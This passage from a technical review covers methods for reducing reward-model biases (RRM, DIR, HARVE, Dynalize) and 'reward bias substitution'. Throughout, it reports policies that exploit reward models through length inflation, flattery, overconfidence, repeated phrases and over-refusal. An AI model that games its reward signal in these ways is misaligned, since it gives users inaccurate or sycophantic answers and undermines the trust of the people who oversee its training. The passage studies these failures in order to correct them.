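| Ordinary, best-of-64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best-of-64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

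DPO's 19-point gain in length-controlled win rate mostly reflects shorter responses, since the unadjusted win rate rose by only two points. The best-of-N results are more impressive. Going from 8 to 64 candidates raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM and by fewer than four with the ordinary reward model, so RRM's scores held up better under stronger selection. But even best-of-64 applies only mild optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the starting policy. The tied pairs contributed little, since the DPO policy still reached a win rate of 51.7% without them.

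Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers. They then added the same phrase to 5% to 50% of the candidates in best-of-N sampling. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, and a similar test with an emoji gave the same result.

RRM's procedure can also improve reward models that have already been trained. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five such models from other groups, and accuracy on three benchmarks of superficial bias rose by 4.2 to 4.8 points on average.

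### DIR: limiting what the score can reveal

DIR needs more guidance than RRM because the developer has to choose an attribute and label every pair with it, but it can then target that attribute directly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent, so it also detects curved relationships that a correlation can miss.

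The reward model is trained to maximise

I(P; x, y₁, y₂) − λ · I(P; b)

where P is the preference that the reward model predicts, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and b is the attribute label. For length, b records whether the chosen response is the longer one. The first term rewards predictions that draw on the content of the responses, the second penalises predictions that reveal the attribute, and λ sets the balance.

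Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so DIR replaces the first with a lower bound and the second with an upper bound. Raising the lower bound guarantees a minimum amount of useful information, and reducing the upper bound limits the unwanted information. The lower bound is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant, so the first half of the method is ordinary reward-model training.

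The upper bound requires a second, very small network. It looks at Δh, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, and outputs q, its probability for each value of the label. The penalty is

Penalty = average of log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)

The first average uses each pair's own label, and the second uses labels from across the batch. Suppose the labels split evenly, and the network is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The penalty is then 0.88 nats, although the network's guesses carry only 0.37 nats of information about the labels. If the network does no better than chance and gives each label a probability of 0.5, both averages equal log 0.5 and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between the small network, which learns to predict the attribute, and the reward model, which learns to make the attribute harder to predict.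 The bound depends on the quality of the small network, because a weak one may miss information that is still there.

To study length bias, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model on the Skywork preference data, a public set of about 80,000 pairs. The chosen examples average 623 tokens, including the prompt, and the rejected ones 707. An ordinary reward model trained on this data still gave scores that had a correlation of 0.533 with length on the benchmark RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared.

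They then trained two policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. With DIR, the policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from an average of 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.9% for ALBM, which restores some of the length reward. A fixed penalty per token lowered the average to 61.4%. On a separate set of difficult chat prompts, DIR's policy averaged 679 tokens per answer and ALBM's averaged 722.

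About three-quarters of DIR's improvement came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The Skywork reward model, which has no length correction, also raised that score to 49.0%, so the rise has little to do with debiasing. Without the trivia questions, DIR's gain over the starting model shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9, though DIR still has the best average. The second policy, which had no earlier preference training, improved from 55.7% to 59.3%, and its gains were spread more evenly. All these scores come after a single epoch of training, so they show that DIR's reward was useful but not how it would behave in a much longer run.

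### What a correlation of 0.468 means

Squaring the correlations shows that a linear fit on length explains 22% of the variance in DIR's scores, down from 28%. The reduction is modest, but the target isn't zero because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues, part of the correlation reflects real information. If true quality had a correlation of 0.4 with length, a perfect reward model's scores would too, and DIR's 0.468 would be close to ideal. If quality were unrelated to length, the whole 0.468 would be error.

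The figure also pools answers to different prompts, as ODIN's correlation did. If coding answers are longer and score higher than chat answers, that raises the correlation without affecting how answers to the same prompt compare, which is all that GRPO and best-of-N depend on.

RM-Bench itself offers a better test, whose design Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally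 well on all three groups. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance on the hard comparisons.

DIR's reward model scored 88.9% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons but 47.9% on the hard ones, where it preferred the longer or better-formatted wrong answer slightly more than half the time. Extra detail may deserve some reward, but not enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Much of the remaining correlation is therefore probably bias, although RM-Bench's styles mix length with formatting.

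Stronger debiasing narrows the accuracy gap between hard and easy comparisons, partly by lowering accuracy on the easy ones. When Li and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy rose to 64.4% on the hard comparisons but fell to 74.9% on the easy ones and from 73.6% to 71.3% on the normal ones. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell, so they kept λ at 1. Wang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they retrained a reward model on the Skywork data, reweighting each pair based on its estimated effect on RM-Bench. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy barely changed.

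Part of the drop in accuracy on easy comparisons is harmless, because the reward model had been getting some of them right for the wrong reason, by preferring elaborate answers. But a large gain on the hard comparisons alone is weak evidence that a reward model judges better. The normal comparisons, where style can't help, are better evidence, and neither correction improved accuracy on them.

### DIR on flattery and formatting

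Li and colleagues also tested DIR on two other artefacts that they planted in the data. To imitate sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the responses, mostly chosen ones. They then added it to the worse response in each test pair. The ordinary reward model picked the better response 82.6% of the time and DIR 88.6%.

In the formatting test of DIR, added pairs making up about 2% of the data falsely marked a bold or bulleted version as better. These pairs led the ordinary reward model to prefer bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR brought both figures close to 50%, and average accuracy across four RewardBench categories rose from 84.5% to 88.7%.

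These tests suit DIR well because the researchers knew exactly which responses contained the artefact, whereas real flattery is harder to label than a fixed phrase. Correcting two artefacts at once also weakened each correction. When DIR targeted length and flattery together, accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, so less than a third of the original six-point gain remained. The correlation with length was 0.445, compared with 0.424 when DIR targeted length alone and 0.481 with no correction. Li and colleagues did not train any policies on the flattery or formatting models.

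### HARVE: editing the output layer

RRM and DIR both require training a reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from one that is already trained. The model's score is a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the vector of features that represent the response and w is the vector of their weights. HARVE changes only w.

It needs matched pairs of a sound ("gold") response and a "hacked" one that looks as good but contains a particular flaw. The edit has four steps:

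1. Find the three or four kinds of flaw on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, keep only the training pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked response.
3. Average the difference between the two representations, h(hacked) − h(gold). This gives one direction per kind of flaw.
4. Reduce the part of w that lies along those directions: w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto the space they span and α is the strength of the edit.

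Suppose w is (2, 1), the gold response has h = (2, 1) and the hacked one has h = (2, 4). The hacked response scores higher, 8 to 5. The two differ only in the second number, so we remove that direction. With α = 1, w becomes (2, 0) and both responses score 4. With α = 1.25, w becomes (2, −0.25) and the gold response scores higher, 3.75 to 3.

In general, the edit multiplies the hacked responses' average lead by 1 − α among the training pairs that fooled the reward model. The lead disappears at α = 1 and becomes a deficit above 1. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited models penalise the features of hacked responses rather than ignoring them. One kind of flaw the edit targeted in all eight models was the removal of caveats such as "likely" or "generally". A policy trained against such a model might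 learn to hedge everything, though nobody has tested this.

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench to find the directions and test the edits. It has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and gold answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students checked the results. The flaws include invented court cases, a reversed burden of proof, and disclaimers in place of an answer. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the gold ones, so length does little to distinguish them. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

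The eight unedited reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the gold answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each had weaknesses. For example, one 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly in only 21% of the pairs with missing caveats.

HARVE used just 157 pairs to find its directions, and some directions are based on as few as three examples. On the flaws it targeted, it raised average accuracy across the eight models from 62.3% to 86.2%, compared with 69.6% for the better of two fine-tuning baselines that used the same pairs. On the remaining flaws, average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.9%, less than the 82.1% from fine-tuning. Accuracy on these remaining flaws fell slightly for three of the eight models, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all of them.

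Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons also rose, from 56.4% to 61.7%. This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it looks, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench when choosing α and did not report results on the easy comparisons, where DIR and the reweighted data reduced accuracy. The largest gain, 21 points, came from the model with the strongest edit.

Some artefacts may also be too complex for a single direction to capture. *One Bias After Another* similarly removed directions from five reward models. This reduced their length bias, but their sycophancy and preference for the writing style of particular language models largely remained. HARVE's directions contain more than general style. When Liu and colleagues removed only a direction for long, polished writing, accuracy on the targeted flaws fell by 0.8 points on average, whereas removing the full directions raised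 it by 16.7.

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against a model edited with HARVE, so its effect on over-optimisation is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from BiasReducer, a later method by the same lead author that also edits w. BiasReducer learns an edit for each attribute on a named list, which includes length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new set of responses, it applies the edits for the attributes that most affect their scores.

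Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with and without BiasReducer's edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. Without the edits, the Qwen3-4B policy's answers grew from 274 to 331 words, but their quality rating hardly changed (4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). With the edits, answers averaged 285 words and were rated 4.53. The Llama 3.2 policy's quality rating was about 4.0 either way, but its answers were shorter and less sycophantic with the edits. The benefits of editing the output layer can therefore last through some optimisation, at least when answers are judged once at the end of training.

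### What each method must know in advance

| Method | What the developer supplies | What it is likely to miss | Policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Ordinary preference pairs | Artefacts that depend on the prompt | DPO |
| DIR | A label for each pair, such as which response is longer | Any attribute without a label | PPO and DPO, for length only |
| HARVE | Matched gold and hacked responses | Flaws unlike the examples | None |

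Of the three, only RRM can remove an artefact nobody has noticed, which matters because a policy may exploit one before anyone notices it. However, RRM relies on a broad assumption that also discards some legitimate preferences. DIR needs labels, which a program can easily produce for length or bold text, but someone has to decide what counts as flattery. HARVE's examples are the most expensive to make, since its legal pairs needed attorneys, but it needs only a few dozen and can capture flaws that no simple rule describes, such as a missing element in a legal test.

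The knowledge can also go out of date as the policy changes. DIR's labels and HARVE's examples cover responses that existed before training began, and RRM rebalances only the features found in its preference data. If a new pattern appears in the policy's responses, the developer has to notice it and correct the reward model again, for instance by retraining it on responses that exposed its faults.

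## A length penalty that shifted the problem to overconfidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one artefact drives a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they produced the effect with a simple penalty on response length.

### The token-penalty experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family scored the attempts, and a length penalty lowered each score:

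Reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, an attempt that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score more than four points higher to rank above it after the penalty.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, which each policy answered with a single letter. TriviaQA has open-ended factual questions, for which each policy also gave a probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

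| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured within bands of similar confidence. The last row is the chance that a random right answer came with higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 50% would mean that confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

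The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower at λ = 8 than at λ = 0, and the policy was slightly more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have missed both changes.

The runs at λ = 0 tested whether reinforcement learning could have caused the damage without any penalty. They used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the penalised runs, and confidence, accuracy and calibration barely changed from the starting model. The penalty was the only difference, so it must have caused the damage.

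The gap between the policy's average stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Falling accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 extra points, and rising confidence for only 4. "Overconfidence" describes this result correctly but can mislead about its cause, which was mainly that the policy was wrong more often.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the losses at λ = 4 were of borderline statistical significance. The researchers think it unlikely that the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also have lowered accuracy, but they did not check.

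### Why confidence?

The proposed mechanism is that hedging takes up tokens and reward models already score hedged answers lower. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the one used in this experiment, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, although a sensible reward model would do the opposite. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A length penalty lowers the reward for hedging further, so a policy can raise its reward by dropping hedges.

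This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the score of the trained policy's own responses depended more on confidence. They also measured confidence by asking the policy for a number, which is not the same as measuring how much it hedges in ordinary answers. The mechanism also doesn't explain the larger effect, because removing a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong.

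The same reward model had other flaws for a policy to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger model's judgement. Of the 17 attributes they tested, the reward model rewarded 10 that the stronger model marked down, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. The audit didn't cover confidence.

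In an earlier study with larger policies, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar length penalty with PPO to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. They showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy, so the study supports the idea that the penalty replaces one fault with another but does not measure the effect.

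### An illustration with two features

This example uses made-up numbers to show how removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose length and confidence are both normally distributed across the starting model's responses, each with a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so shorter responses tend to be more confident. The reward is one point per unit of length plus one per unit of confidence, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1.

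The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With normally distributed features, this leaves the spread unchanged and moves the averages by

Shift = (covariance matrix × weights) / β

Length shifts by 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and confidence shifts by the same amount. The table shows the effect of changing only the weight on length.

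| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original reward) | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 0 (length weight removed) | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 (length penalised) | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Removing the length weight doubles the increase in confidence, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. The original reward for length had limited this increase, because long responses tend to be less confident. Length also falls below its starting average, even though the reward no longer depends on it, because the confident responses that training now favours tend to be short. Keeping half the length weight would hold length steady, but confidence would still rise more than under the original reward.

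The sign of the correlation between length and confidence determines whether removing the length weight increases or decreases the shift in confidence. If the correlation were +0.5, the original reward would shift both features by 1.5, and removing the length weight would reduce the shifts to 0.5 for length and 1.0 for confidence. If the two features were uncorrelated, confidence would shift by 1.0 with or without the correction.

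### Six outcomes of a correction

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality went up or down and whether any artefact other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other artefacts unchanged | Another artefact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
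| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 runs count as harmful substitution if we treat TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the other artefact. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for uncontaminated success, because quality improves and people notice the side effect only if they look for it.

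The taxonomy treats both kinds of substitution as one outcome and adds a sixth, sensitivity to the audit data, in which the same correction method leads to different results depending on which responses the developer used to estimate the bias. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward included length plus its square. Audit data centred on a typical length gave an estimated length weight of 1.0, so the correction penalised length, and true quality fell by 0.10. Audit data of unusually short responses gave a weight of −1.4, so the correction rewarded length, and true quality rose by 0.14.

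Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful. Developers can tell which by trying weaker versions. If one of them beats the original reward, the correction was too strong. If none does, the feature carried real information about quality, and rescaling the correction won't help. The mathematics experiment tested four strengths of length correction in this way, and only the weakest improved on the starting model.

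One weakness of the scheme is that it counts a change in either direction as contamination. A length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would be labelled a "contaminated" success, though most developers would welcome that change. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a report on a correction should give the direction and size of each change.

### Why audit data cannot settle the question

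Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such audit data can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data, so any score based on these is the same in all four. Each response has three features: length, a second artefact and true quality. These are uncorrelated in the audit data. The reward model gives one point per unit of each feature, and the correction removes the weight on length.

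Only the starting model differs, specifically in which features tend to occur together in its responses. The formula from the two-feature illustration, again with β = 1, gives the effect of the correction.

| Correlation of length with second artefact | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second artefact | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
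| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The 0.1 stands for any small positive correlation. In the first case, the starting model's long responses tend to be worse, so quality improves when the reward stops favouring length. In the last case, they tend to be better, so the same correction lowers quality. The second artefact decreases in the two middle cases, which still count as contamination and substitution because any change in that artefact counts. With a correlation of −0.5, it would increase instead, and the proof would work equally well.

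The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but not how often. It also assumes that the audit data differ from the starting model's own responses. If they are instead samples from the starting model, a developer who knows β can weight each response by e^(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would look like. That estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when the trained policy mostly produces responses that the starting model almost never did.

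Audit scores do have some predictive value. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimised a policy against each one. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with that of PPO. Such scores are worth checking when choosing among reward models, but the outcome can still differ considerably from what they suggest.

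According to a second theorem, the developer can determine the outcome by measuring true quality and every relevant artefact in the responses of both trained policies. The proof is short because the definitions of the outcomes use exactly those measurements. In practice, true quality is hard to measure and nobody has a complete list of artefacts, so even a careful test can only rule out substitution among the features it tracks.

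The paper recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short training run, on at least two starting models from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It also recommends reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score doesn't change the rankings or their accuracy, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore look gentler than the original reward simply because the policy has moved less.

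### Two published length corrections under best-of-N

The researchers next tested two existing corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward model's score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length. The method fits a smooth curve of score against length across many responses, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that response's length. It uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length and gives the most weight to responses close to that length.

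Suppose responses of about 500 characters average 2 points and responses of about 1,500 characters average 5. Subtracting these averages leaves a short response that scored 3.5 with 1.5 points and a long one that scored 6 with 1 point, so the short one now ranks higher. The method needs no retraining and can process 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It raised RewardBench scores by about three points on average across 33 reward models. But it assumes that true quality has no average relation to length, so it can remove too much for the same reason as ODIN.

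The other correction is the probe from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a direction for length from a reward model's internal representations.

Lamparth and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt, then used five reward models to pick the best response, with and without each correction. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, calibration appeared to remove almost all of the length bias. The average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled across all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

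But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and the results were different there. The first two columns of figures below show the average correlation among responses to the same prompt. The last two show how often the corrected reward model's choice beat the uncorrected one's after adjusting for length, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
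|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration strengthened the correlation in three of the five models, and two of those three also switched from preferring longer responses to preferring shorter ones. On school mathematics problems, the correlation became stronger in four of the five models, in favour of longer responses. With the AllenAI model, accuracy on those problems dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

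Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose average scores are about one point higher for every extra 100 tokens a prompt needs, but length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve rises at the same rate, so subtracting it penalises the longer of two answers that the reward model scored equally. On mathematics, harder problems probably lead to longer answers and lower scores, so the curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length.

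These results give good reason to be cautious about pooled statistics, but weaker reason to reject calibration. The win rates stayed within two percentage points of 50%. The researchers ran the method at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. The comparison also favoured the probe, because it learned from responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares. Three of the five researchers had helped to develop the probe. Fitting the calibration curve to differences within each prompt might remove much of the problem.

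The probe's one failure, with the AllenAI model, is more worrying. The probe moved the within-prompt correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, but its choices won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result in the table. So a near-zero correlation doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even when it's measured on the right responses. Nobody tracked other artefacts in this test, so we can't tell whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

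### Does shortening answers encourage flattery?

Substitution can occur only between artefacts that are correlated in the policy's responses. To check whether length and sycophancy are correlated, the researchers analysed existing data from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 14,375 replies from eight language models, all to posts where other users had decided that the poster was at fault.

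Replies that a language-model judge rated as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This contradicts the usual view that flattery makes replies longer. Disagreeing politely takes more explanation than agreeing. If the link between agreement and shorter replies holds during training, a length penalty could favour agreement.

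Other evidence on the link is mixed. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on the same posts, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two further studies with conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their replies from 877 to 734 characters. But Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also became worse on the other, which implies that penalising length might reduce both.

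The token-penalty experiment's test for sycophancy was inconclusive. The researchers asked each policy "are you sure?" after it answered and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. This happened 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, with no significant change. The starting model already gave in 65% of the time, which may have left little room for an increase, and giving in under pressure is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct. The Reddit study therefore shows a correlation in some settings, but not that a length penalty makes policies sycophantic.

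### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show success as the taxonomy defines it.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in trained policies or selected responses, but other artefacts were not fully tracked | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

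The first group includes the two corrections whose failures appeared only in the best-of-N test, and the rebalanced preference data of Singhal and colleagues. The policy trained with that data won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on technical questions but only 44% on dialogue. ODIN, RRM and FiMi-RM belong to the second group, and DIR belongs to the third.

Srivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to the required evidence, because they tracked refusals as well as length. Best-of-N with their corrected reward model refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than with the uncorrected one. This problem was much larger in the retrained reward model from *Patterning in Practice*. Its accuracy fell by 44 points on one set of safety comparisons, because the reweighting had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.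 Nobody trained a policy against that reward model, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn its tendency to favour refusals.

Researchers whose corrections fall into the second group tested policies or selected responses, and judges preferred the results overall. They can reasonably argue that this preference already reflects the net effect, because a good judge should have counted any added overconfidence against the answers. Also, no one can prove that no other artefact changed, because the list of possible artefacts is endless. The survey uses "not certified" to mean that evidence is missing, not that the method failed.

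This reply is a convincing defence of the reported gains, but a less convincing reason not to look further, because a judge can miss the same errors as the reward model. Hosking and colleagues (2024), cited in the survey, found that human raters are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The token-penalty experiment shows how much the choice of test matters, since a 15-point loss on TriviaQA did not show up on MMLU.

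The experiment has limited bearing on debiased reward models. It used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and its penalty subtracted a fixed amount per token regardless of how much the reward model favoured length. The reward model seems to have favoured length only mildly, because responses grew by just 12 tokens without a penalty, although a 256-token cap during training may have limited that growth. At λ = 4, length returned to roughly its starting level and the losses were small and uncertain. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of forcing a policy to be terse than about the effects of removing an inflated reward for length.

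*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) controls length with no visible loss of chat quality by rescaling rewards instead of subtracting a fixed penalty per token. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, ordinary GRPO doubled the average response length on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so controlling length need not undo the gains from training. But a chat score could fail to reveal a loss of factual accuracy, just as MMLU did, so the result doesn't rule out substitution.

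None of the 30 surveyed works measured confidence in a trained policy, so we do not know whether ODIN or FiMi-RM has the same side effect as the token penalty. A small experiment could test this by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then asking both the same TriviaQA questions.

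## Correcting a reward model with the faults its policy exposed

When a policy exploits a reward model, its responses show which features the reward model overrates. Developers can then penalise those features while training continues, or retrain the reward model on the responses and start again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their penalty method, Dynalize, kept quality high for most of a training run. Retraining the reward model did not, because a new policy exploited the new model too.

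### Training on the reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks whose answers a program can't check. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model learned from people's preferences between stories.

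They used external benchmarks to estimate true quality. For counselling they chose MindEval, which Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. The policy talks with a simulated patient, and a language model rates the policy's counselling from 1 to 6 on five aspects of good practice. For stories they chose EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which uses a language model's ratings to give a score out of 100.

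On both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The MindEval score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at step 200, and the EQ-Bench score dropped from 58.9 to 54.8.

The responses also grew repetitive. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Opening with "Okay" is a fault only when it recurs across many conversations, so a reward model that scores replies one at a time is unlikely to penalise it. The policy's reasoning also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

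### How Dynalize writes and applies penalties

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its scores:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 attempts from the previous step, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees each attempt's score and whether that score was above the average for its prompt.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits in the above-average attempts, since training already discourages the rest. It can add one penalty at a time, with a short description, and needs evidence from at least two prompts.
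3. A second pass discards the new penalty if an active one already covers the same behaviour.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every attempt in training against all active penalties at once.
5. Each penalty that an attempt triggers costs it 0.5 points.
6. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled attempts triggers it any more.

The training reward is therefore

Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

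In counselling, one penalty applies to replies that ask several questions at once, and another to filler openings such as "Okay, so". In creative writing, a penalty applies to stories whose villain adopts the hero's worldview after one short speech. Training continues while the search for new penalties runs in the background.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one counselling prompt. The first opens with "Okay" and asks two questions, which triggers two penalties. Baldo and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

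| Attempt | Reward model's score | Advantage without penalties | Penalties triggered | Reward | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | +0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| Mean | 1.0 | | | 0.75 | |

The policy now learns to avoid A, the attempt the reward model scored highest. The other three attempts' advantages rise because the penalties lower the group mean. In the experiments, each group had 16 attempts, so one violation lowered an attempt's own advantage by about 0.47 and raised every other attempt's by 0.03.

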